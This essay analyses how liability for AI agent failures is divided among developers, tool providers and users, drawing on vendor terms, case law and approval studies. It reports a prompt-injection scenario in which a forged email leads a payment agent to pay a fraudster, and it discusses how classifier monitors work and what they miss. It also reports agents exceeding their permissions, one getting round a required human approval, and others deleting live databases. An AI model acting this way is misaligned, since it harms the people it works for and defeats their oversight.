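# Allocating residual risk between agent developers, tool providers and end users

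## The parties to an agent deployment and the risk that remains

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to plan a task and carry it out over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. It acts through tools, which are mostly ordinary code for doing things like searching the web, editing a file or sending a payment. Businesses already use agents to write software, handle customer requests and arrange calendars. Often one company builds the agent, other companies supply the tools, and the person who sets the task had no part in making either.

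Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them. Developers can train and test agents to reduce these failures, tool providers can limit what their tools will do, and users can supervise the work and lock down their machines. Residual risk is the chance and size of the loss that remains after every party has applied its safeguards. A contract may assign that loss in advance, or a court or statute may assign it afterwards. Otherwise, it stays with whoever suffered it first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for agents' failures. This is a slight overstatement, since the European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, though it did not write those rules mainly for agents.

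### From an instruction to a payment

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from the printing company. The agent runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, can read the firm's email, and can send money through a payment company's tool. Unknown to the bookkeeper, a fraudster has emailed the firm claiming that the printing company has changed banks and that payments must go to a new account.

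The agent software first sends the instruction to the model, together with a list of the available tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models then return a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. Code outside the model performs the operation and sends back the result, and the model either makes another request or stops. The model never receives the tool's code, only a schema (a description of the inputs the tool accepts) and the results, so it picks a tool based on that description. When the model returns a request, neither the bookkeeper nor the payment company has seen it yet, and only the agent developer's software can drop it.

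In the example, the model first outputs a request to search the inbox. The search returns the invoice and the fraudster's email to the model as text. The model then outputs a request for a payment with the printer's name, the right amount and the fraudster's account number.

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a fixed order for approving actions. Claude Code first applies rules the user wrote in advance, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. It then allows most reads, and most edits inside the working folder, without asking. For the remaining actions, it either asks the person for approval or, in "auto mode", passes the action to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks it. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's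 *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent can take over requests that would otherwise go to the user. The bookkeeper may therefore never see the payment request, because a model can approve it instead.

A person who does get a prompt can open the original invoice and compare account numbers, provided the prompt shows the account number. The requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier contain the user's messages and most of the agent's actions but no tool results, because Anthropic strips these out to keep hostile text away from the classifier. This is a sensible defence, but it means the classifier would receive a payment to the printer, as instructed, and no invoice to check the number against. A separate probe scans incoming tool results for suspicious content and might flag the forged email before the model acts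 on it.

After approval, the request goes to the payment company's server. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to other companies' tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's software kits have passed 400 million downloads a month. The protocol requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The payment company can therefore see the account number and the amount, and can refuse a new payee or a large sum. It cannot see the bookkeeper's instruction or the email the account number came from, and it cannot tell from the protocol whether anyone agreed to the payment. The specification requires the application containing the agent to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. A tool provider can, however, mark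 a tool as requiring user interaction, in which case Claude Code asks the person even in auto mode.

Whether anyone approved an action and what it can reach once it runs are separate questions. OpenAI gives Codex separate controls for the two, an approval policy and a "sandbox", which sets technical limits on where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. For a payment, the closest equivalent to a sandbox is the login the firm gives the agent. If that login has a low payment cap, the loss stops at the cap. Otherwise the full amount leaves the firm's account, and the printer, who could see none of this, learns only that the invoice is still unpaid.

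Agent developers have even fewer chances to intervene when Anthropic runs a tool's code on its own servers, as it does for web search and a few other tools. The operation has usually finished before the developer's software receives anything. The developer can leave such a tool switched off, but normally cannot stop an individual call.

### The chain of actors

The bookkeeper's case involved an agent developer, a tool provider and an end user, but real deployments often involve more parties. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the fullest list. It names seven actors and, in an annex, sets out what each can and cannot control. IMDA, a government agency, convened more than 20 people from universities, law firms, government and industry in spring 2026. The group included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google but no one from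 a consumer association, which is relevant to its views on what risk consumers should carry.

| Actor in IMDA's chain | Controls | Does not control | Closest party in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | How others adapt and instruct the model | Agent developer, if the same company |
| Tooling provider | The tool's functions, access controls, rate limits | When an agent calls the tool, and for what purpose | Tool provider |
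| Platform provider | Terms of use and security of the platform on which others build agents | What they build and how people use it | Agent developer |
| System provider | The agent's standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How customers use the agent and rely on it | Agent developer |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions, access to company data, oversight procedures | Design flaws, tool outages | End user |
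| End user | Instructions, monitoring, approvals | Design flaws, tool outages | End user |
| Third party | Almost nothing | The whole chain | None |

These roles do not always match the parties in a real deployment. One company can hold several roles. In Claude Code, Anthropic is the model developer and system provider, and it also supplies the web search tool. Sometimes there is no separate tool provider, because application builders write most of the tools that Claude calls, though these tools may rely on another company's service. The end user and the deployer can also be different parties. The bookkeeper gives the instruction and clicks the button, while the firm chose the agent, granted it access to the bank and loses the money.

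IMDA and the EU's AI Act use "deployer" to mean an organisation that puts an AI system to its own use, which is the meaning used below. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, instead apply it to the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose. Their main point holds under either definition. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know what they want done but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already found. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that some risks appear only when a model is used with a particular set of tools in a particular setting, so a model developer could not remove them all beforehand.

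### Where the remaining risk comes from

Some losses begin with the agent's own error, without an attacker or a faulty instruction. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude selected a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions. A member of IMDA's group knew of an agent that needed the head of engineering to authorise a change to live software. He was off work in another time zone and could not be reached, and the agent found a way round the approval.

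Prompt injection needs an adversary who plants text, such as the fraudster's email, to make an agent that reads it follow the adversary's instructions. The risk varies a good deal between products. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automated review. However, Anthropic was comparing its own models with a rival's, and the testers had tuned the 72 scenarios against an older Claude model. A fixed set of attacks also cannot show that no new attack would work.

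A tool can be at fault because it malfunctions or because its description misleads the model about what it does. It can also be at fault when it works exactly as its provider intended but is too powerful for the job, like a payment tool that sends any sum to any account when the task only requires paying known suppliers. The user can create a similar risk by poorly securing the host, meaning the machine and accounts the agent can reach. An agent that finds an administrator's password in an open file can do whatever the administrator can.

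The remaining case, a careless instruction or approval, is hard to fit to the definition of residual risk. If the bookkeeper clicks "allow" without reading, one can say either that a safeguard failed or that the bookkeeper failed to apply one. A vendor will naturally take the second view. But if a known share of users click without reading, the vendor can predict these lapses just as it can predict its classifier's misses, and might fairly count them as part of its own design's failure rate. Much of the dispute over who should pay depends on which view one takes.

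The sources of risk are also hard to separate after a loss. The misdirected payment required the fraudster's email, a model that treated it as genuine, a tool that accepted a new payee without delay, a login with no cap, and approval from a person or a system. If any one of these had been missing, the money probably would not have moved. Some members of IMDA's group doubted that anyone could establish what went wrong inside an agent, partly because the reasoning a model writes out is not a reliable record of why it acted.

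### The legal terms

Lawyers have a few concepts for deciding who is responsible in such cases. The details differ between countries, and the versions described here come from the common law, the judge-made tradition that Singapore shares with England and most of the United States.

A contract lets the parties divide losses in advance, but it ordinarily binds only them, a rule known as privity. The firm accepted the agent developer's terms of use, so those terms can shift a loss between the two, though some statutes limit unfair terms. If the agent had instead published the firm's inbox, strangers named in the emails would be third parties who never agreed to the terms, so the developer could not use the terms to defeat their claims. But the developer could have obtained an indemnity, a promise by the firm to cover what the developer has to pay to others. The strangers would then collect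 from the developer, and the developer would collect from the firm, so the firm, as the user, would still bear the loss.

Third parties usually sue in negligence, which is the failure to take reasonable care when the law requires it. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. In Singapore, this depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, how close the relationship between the two was, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The claimant must then prove that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The best-known form is product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, though the claimant must still prove that the product was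 defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Contributory fault is the injured party's own carelessness, and it reduces what that party can recover. If the firm loses €8,000 and a court finds it one quarter to blame, it recovers €6,000. If the court holds several defendants jointly liable, the firm may collect the whole €6,000 from any of them, such as the agent developer. The developer can then seek contribution from the payment company, which means recovering that company's share. Under joint liability, the claimant does not have to argue over which defendant did what, and the other defendants bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt.

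### Responsibility on paper

None of these rules makes a clause in a vendor's terms decisive by itself, and scholars disagree about how much effect such a clause has. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a user who accepts a tool's terms and conditions takes on responsibility for using it safely, leaving the provider responsible for little beyond serious bugs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) focuses on control instead, and argues that being recorded as a system's owner does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

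Economists who study accident law would place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. With agents, several parties can each prevent part of the loss, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that any party a rule fully shields from the loss will tend to spend too little on prevention. As a rough precedent, Gardhouse and colleagues cite the American software industry, where providers have passed risk management to end users, and they warn that this can make risk management less effective when the users lack practical control. When a vendor's terms make the user responsible for whatever the agent does, does the loss actually stay with the user, and should it?

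## What vendor terms and documentation assign to the user

Vendors write about the user's responsibility in product documentation, contracts and policies on security reports, which have different legal effects. Anthropic's advice to keep backups of important files is a safety instruction. A court might count ignoring it as contributory fault, but the advice does not settle who pays for a loss. A contract clause limiting Anthropic's liability to a year's fees settles who pays, at least between Anthropic and its customer. A policy on security reports only describes, for researchers, which flaws a vendor will treat as bugs, so a user who loses money through some other flaw has not thereby agreed to bear the loss.

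However, advice can become a contractual duty. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require companies that build on its models to follow its documentation, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) require individuals to comply with any documentation and guidelines OpenAI makes available. A user who ignores a warning on a help page may therefore breach their contract.

### Instructions on the product pages

An earlier version of Anthropic's security page for Claude Code made users responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. By November 2026, auto mode was the default, and Anthropic listed reviewing commands as only one of several best practices. This change makes sense, because users cannot review commands that the software never shows them. Users still have to secure their machines, because Claude Code's command sandbox is optional, and without it a command the user approves can write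 anywhere the user's account can. They also have to choose their tools carefully, because Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory but does not audit the security of any Model Context Protocol server.

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work with files, email and web pages. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch instead for odd patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. It also tells them that they remain responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf, including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks run even when the user's computer is off, and Anthropic acknowledges that users cannot monitor them in real time.

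The two statements can both be true. An employer is responsible for an employee's work because the employer delegated it, even without watching every step and whether or not a closer check would have caught a mistake. If users are responsible for Cowork's work for the same reason, it would be odd for Anthropic to fault a user for missing a bad command.

Anthropic handles part of host security for Cowork by running the agent's code in a temporary, isolated environment on its own servers. The user decides which folders, apps and websites the agent can reach. During "computer use", Claude clicks and types on the user's own screen, where neither the isolation nor the prompt that normally appears before Claude permanently deletes a file applies. Connected tools that the user has set to "Always allow" also skip the automated action check, unless the tool's provider has marked them as destructive.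 Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork's browser tools for anything involving sensitive information. The bookkeeper from the earlier example could hardly follow that advice while paying invoices through a banking website, yet Anthropic lists financial transactions among the things users are responsible for.

OpenAI leaves less of the initial setup to the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, and requests to go beyond those limits go to the user unless the user has chosen automated review. Web searches return pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to recently planted malicious text. A user can remove both the sandbox and the approvals, for instance with a setting called "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox" (or "yolo"), which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk and does not recommend.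 Leaving the resulting loss with the user is then easier to defend, because the user knowingly chose to go against a clear warning. The case is less clear-cut for people who run Codex inside a container (a walled-off software environment), where the sandbox may not work, because OpenAI itself tells them to switch the sandbox off and have the container provide the isolation. For computer use, requests for access to an app go to the user even when OpenAI's reviewer agent handles other approvals.

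OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines and can message through chat apps. Its *Security trust model* assumes that one person, or a team whose members trust each other, controls the agent and its host. Anyone who can edit the agent's configuration counts as trusted. By default, the agent runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which the maintainers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They also close prompt injection reports that do not involve bypassing a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

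Suppose a researcher shows that a malicious web page made an OpenClaw agent send a private file to a stranger. If the agent already had permission to read the file and send messages, the attack crossed no boundary, and the maintainers would close the report. If the page had made the agent break out of its sandbox to reach the file, they would treat it as a bug. They reason that anyone running an agent should assume an attacker can manipulate the model, and should limit the damage it can do. This is sound engineering as long as no model reliably resists injection, but it works poorly with OpenClaw's defaults. When an agent can already run any command on the host, an injected instruction has few boundaries left to cross, so losses are least likely to count as a bug for the users with the least protection.

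OpenClaw's *Security* describes the product's defaults as conservative, which is fair with regard to strangers. The software normally accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. But these settings do not filter an email or web page that the owner asks the agent to read. An older, fuller OpenClaw guide warned that no setup is "perfectly secure" and called the software both a product and an experiment. It told users to run a security audit command regularly and load only plugins they trust.

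### How the contracts allocate the loss

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individuals in the United States and much of the world, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf. The user also agrees not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on the Cowork page. OpenAI added similar terms for what it calls "dots and related agentic features". Users are responsible for the actions these features take, must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, and must promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. OpenAI also states that it has not verified other companies' apps and that people use them at their own risk.

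In a contract, "responsible" could mean that the user cannot blame the vendor, that the user must answer to third parties, or both. Four other kinds of clause assign risk more precisely.

The first is a disclaimer of warranties. A warranty is a promise about quality, and without one a malfunction may not be a breach of contract. Both companies supply their services "as is", so a customer whose agent fails has to find another basis for a claim, such as negligence.

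An exclusion then removes certain categories of loss from any successful claim. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use, these include lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. The terms also cap the total for all other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Both limits apply to negligence and strict product liability claims as well as contract claims, even where the loss was foreseeable. The limits are mutual, so they also protect the customer from large claims by Anthropic.

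Suppose a firm pays $200 a month for an agent, and the agent wipes its order database. The firm loses $50,000 in profit and data worth $20,000, and pays engineers $30,000 to rebuild its systems. Even if the firm proves Anthropic was negligent, the exclusion removes the profit and the data, leaving $30,000. The cap then reduces that to $2,400, a year's fees, and the firm bears the other $97,600. Without the cap, the firm would recover at most $30,000, while removing only the exclusion would still leave it with $2,400. It would also recover $2,400 if the loss were ten times larger.

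A misdirected payment would probably not fall under the excluded categories, since the firm has lost money it already had. The cap would still apply.

The excluded categories include some of the most likely results of an agent's error. The security newsletter secureagentics reports that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, at a time when the customer had forbidden changes. *Agent Liability and Insurance* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a finding by the law firm Clifford Chance that most technology contracts exclude the losses that defective agent output is most likely to cause. Software vendors wrote such exclusions long before there were agents, which delete and send things that earlier programs mostly left to a person.

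The limits are tighter for beta services, and vendors often release new agent features as betas. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for a beta service at the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees, and provide no indemnity. Cowork on the web and on phones is a beta for Team plan customers, so a small firm that starts a task from a phone may have less protection than one that uses the desktop app.

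The fourth kind of clause is an indemnity, and the vendors' indemnities cover little that an agent does. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's covers a deleted database, a leaked inbox or a payment to a fraudster. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against claims that their authorised use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property rights, and the cap does not apply to this promise. OpenAI gives business customers a similar indemnity, but withholds it if they ignored the safety features it provided or if the output came from another company's offering. Both companies also exclude output combined with products they did not supply, and much of an agent's work involves such combinations. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 terms, notes that Google and IBM offered similar protection, with exceptions of their own and generally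 not for free users.

OpenClaw has no comparable contract. Its makers release it under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that disclaims all warranties and liability.

| | Claude Code | Claude Cowork | Codex and ChatGPT's agent features | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who secures the host | User, with an optional sandbox; Anthropic in its own cloud sessions | Anthropic for the cloud environment; user for connected folders, apps and sites | For Codex, OpenAI's sandbox by default; user after loosening it | User |
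| Who checks actions | Automated action check by default in the terminal | User, automated action check or nobody, depending on the mode | For Codex, user by default; reviewer agent as an option | Nobody by default, for commands on the host |
| Who vets tools | User; Anthropic reviews listed connectors without auditing servers | User; Anthropic has a directory of verified extensions | User; OpenAI may review apps but does not verify them | User |
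| What the vendor disclaims | Warranties, lost profits, lost data | Warranties, lost profits, lost data | Warranties, lost profits, lost data | All warranties and liability |
| Cap | Business: 12 months' fees. US consumer: six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Same, but at most $1,000 for business betas | Individual outside Europe: 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No liability accepted |
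| What the vendor indemnifies | Intellectual property claims, business only | Intellectual property claims, business only, no betas | Intellectual property claims, business only, no betas | Nothing |

Insurance is also becoming less reliable for firms left with a loss. Vaughan reports that in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies cover claims against the firm by outsiders, such as a customer whose records its agent published.

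### Attacking a cap in court: Delta and CrowdStrike

A liability cap protects a vendor only if courts enforce it. Delta Air Lines, a large customer of the security company CrowdStrike, sued to try to get around one. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights over the following days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

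Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. The contract's liability cap would probably limit what Delta could recover for breach of contract alone, so it also alleged gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness, and Georgia courts do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for it. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on even one computer. For the trespass claim, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had changed Delta's systems even though Delta had turned off automatic updates.

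In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims to proceed, along with part of its fraud claim. At that stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or how much Delta could recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer said he expected the court to reject the case or limit damages to single-digit millions.

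The same approach would be harder to use against an agent developer. Delta could point to one basic test that CrowdStrike allegedly skipped. A developer that trains its model against prompt injection, scans incoming text and screens actions before they run can show considerable care, even if an attack still gets through. Gross negligence would be easier to argue if the developer had shipped an agent with a known flaw and no safeguard against it. The trespass argument might carry over better, for instance if the agent took an action the user had explicitly forbidden. But the developer would say that the user had authorised the agent to be on the system by granting it access.

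Delta also had half a billion dollars at stake. A firm that can recover at most $2,400 has little reason to pay lawyers to test whether the cap is valid. Anthropic's business terms require private arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco and rule out class actions, in which many customers could share the cost. OpenAI's US terms for individuals also require arbitration, though users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account and can take small claims to court. The caps may therefore hold in practice mainly because few customers find them worth challenging.

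### Legal limits on disclaimers

Consumers have the strongest protection. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. British law has a similar fairness test and bars businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by their negligence.

Anthropic's consumer terms vary by region. The version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland keeps the clause that makes users responsible for all actions, and caps Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. But Anthropic accepts that it cannot limit its liability for fraud, for death or injury caused by its negligence, or for breach of the consumer's legal right to a service of satisfactory quality that is fit for its purpose. A European consumer who can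 show that an agent was not of satisfactory quality may therefore be able to recover more than the cap. An American consumer with the same loss would have to rely on a general sentence acknowledging that some places do not allow such limits. In an older British version of the terms, Anthropic accepted responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its breach of contract or negligence, but only up to six months' fees or £100.

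The bookkeeper's firm would get none of this, because it is not a consumer. Businesses can generally divide risk between themselves however they like. But in Britain and Singapore, a business that excludes liability for negligence must show that the exclusion is reasonable, and courts consider the parties' bargaining power and which of them could more easily have insured against the loss. A small firm that clicked through standard terms has a better argument against an exclusion than a large company that negotiated its own terms.

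California's rules matter more for many users, since Anthropic and OpenAI both choose Californian law for most of their American customers. A California statute prevents anyone from using a contract to avoid responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that the statute bars contracts from capping damages for wilful injury as well as from excluding them entirely. Courts there have also refused to enforce advance releases from gross negligence, which they describe as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. These exceptions don't cover ordinary negligence, so the contract governs it. If a classifier misses a forged email despite reasonable testing, the vendor has probably not committed even ordinary negligence.

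No disclaimer binds a third party, and EU law does not let a manufacturer contract out of product liability even with the injured consumer. Vendors differ over which customers they ask to indemnify them against third-party claims. Under Anthropic's American consumer terms, individuals indemnify the company against claims related to their use of the service or its actions. Its business customers indemnify it only against claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. secureagentics describes the business indemnity as covering claims from any use of the model's output, which overstates the current wording. In its terms for individual services, OpenAI does roughly the opposite and asks businesses and organisations, but not private users, for an indemnity. An American who uses Claude at home has agreed to carry more of Anthropic's risk to outsiders than a company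 that uses it commercially, which is hard to justify on any theory of who can best manage or insure against such claims.

Vendor contracts also do not change the duties a company has by law. Under British data protection law, secureagentics notes, a company that connects an agent to its customer records decides why and how the agent uses them. The company must therefore report a leak to the regulator and may face a fine.

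### The vendors' case

The best argument for leaving risk with users is that only they know their own systems and stakes. OpenAI bases its responsibility clause on this, telling users they decide what "access, authority, and instructions" the agent gets. For companies, OpenAI gives a similar role to security teams, which need ways to govern what agents can reach and when a person must approve their actions. Anthropic likewise says users can adjust Cowork to their own risk tolerance. The same agent, with the same error rate, could lose one customer's holiday photographs and another's patient records. A vendor charging both the same subscription cannot easily tell them apart. If it had to pay for both losses in full, it would need to raise the price for everyone or refuse the riskier customer. Anthropic tells American consumers that it would not offer the service on these terms without the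 limits on its liability.

This is a good reason to hold users to their own choices, such as connecting a bank account that the task did not require, but a much weaker reason to make them bear the remaining risk. The vendor can measure and change how often a classifier misses an attack, while users do not know the rate and could not improve it if they did. Yet the responsibility clauses do not distinguish between losses from access the user granted against advice and losses from actions the vendor's own software approved contrary to the user's instructions.

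The intellectual property indemnities show that vendors will accept a large risk when they control its cause. Customers cannot inspect the training data, so Anthropic covers claims about it without a cap. Customers cannot inspect Anthropic's classifiers either, although a similar promise for actions the classifiers wrongly approved would be more expensive and harder to define, because the vendor would need to separate the classifiers' mistakes from the customer's bad instructions.

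Vendors also have an interest in how people describe a failure. Vaughan reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live environment and caused a 13-hour outage of one of the company's cloud services in mainland China. Amazon normally required two people to approve such changes but had not extended the rule to agents. It called the incident "user error". Amazon was both the developer and the user, so the label did not shift any loss to another party, but in an ordinary sale it would imply that the customer was at fault.

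IMDA's expert group asked how far developers' disclaimers should extend. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, went a little further in a January 2026 report quoted by secureagentics. It wrote that making end users responsible for governance is "unlikely to be workable in all cases", and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in robust controls before deployment.

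## How well users check what an agent asks to do

A vendor that makes users responsible for an agent's actions assumes that users can control those actions. When the agent asks for approval, users have to read the request and refuse it if it is dangerous. Anthropic ran the largest experiment on how often people do this, to find out whether a classifier could take over approvals in Claude Code. It published the results in August 2026, along with its decision to let the classifier handle approvals by default.

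### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier.

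The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Since testers refused 143 commands in total, the classifier and the testers must have both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

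| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a vendor had let an action run only when both the user and the classifier approved it, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human review would have added about half a percentage point, and users would have had to answer every prompt.

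If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught only 6, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. This is probably because some commands looked less dangerous than others, so both the testers and the classifier were more likely to miss them. A person is most useful as a backup when they make different mistakes from the classifier, but the testers repeated most of its mistakes and made many others.

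A vendor could instead let the classifier decide first and allow the user to overrule it. This could be much worse, because testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If users overruled it at the same rate, the combination would stop only 137. Claude Code has a limited version of this arrangement, in which it goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users who see their first prompt of the day after a series of blocks may well read it more carefully than the testers did, but the experiment did not cover this.

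The experiment has other limits. The testers were probably less careful than someone looking after a live database, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command ran. But knowing they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. The commands were also obviously destructive, whereas the bookkeeper's misdirected payment would look like any other, so the experiment cannot show how often a person or a classifier would catch it.

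Anthropic also did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have done slightly better than the average tester. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an older version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 by the company's own staff. The classifier was therefore not doing well simply by blocking a lot. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, but none of these limitations could easily account for the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

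### Approvals in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. Users may still be reading the prompts, because most are for routine commands and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when there is something worth reading. However, a user may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way, and there is less to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder.

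Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

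*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and traced 105 of them partly to a failure of user review. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (a few reports involved both). The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damaged files.

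Anthropic tried to compare harm under manual approval and auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

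This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag sessions because the agent attempted something harmful, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which the classifier stopped the attempt, and the flagged sessions will be a poor guide to the rate of harm across all use. Still, the figures provide no evidence that manual approval is safer in practice.

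Independent surveys find a similar lack of scrutiny, although they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The overall share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, and reviewing finished code does not reveal whether the agent read a password file while writing it.

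In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. These answers vary a good deal with who is asked and how, but even the higher figure suggests that about half of users don't read carefully, and some who believe they are careful will be wrong.

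### Why attention fades

Habituation is the gradual loss of response to a repeated signal. People who have clicked through a warning many times without consequence come to treat it as routine and eventually barely notice it. Salerno and colleagues cite habituation as a likely reason developers stop reading prompts, and one of their interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation well, although tired or impatient testers would produce the same pattern.

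Security researchers have long argued that ignoring warnings can also be sensible. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who reject security advice may be better off, contrary to the common view that they are lazy. Following the advice takes effort every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare and the average loss per user is small. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read properly, the user spends more than half an hour a day reading requests that are nearly all harmless, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

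For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies. Employees weighed how each security rule would benefit or burden them personally, and complied less once the rules demanded more than they would tolerate. Beautement and colleagues therefore recommended that organisations reserve employees' limited patience for where it matters most. An agent that asks for approval of every routine command uses up the user's patience on trivial requests, leaving little for a dangerous one.

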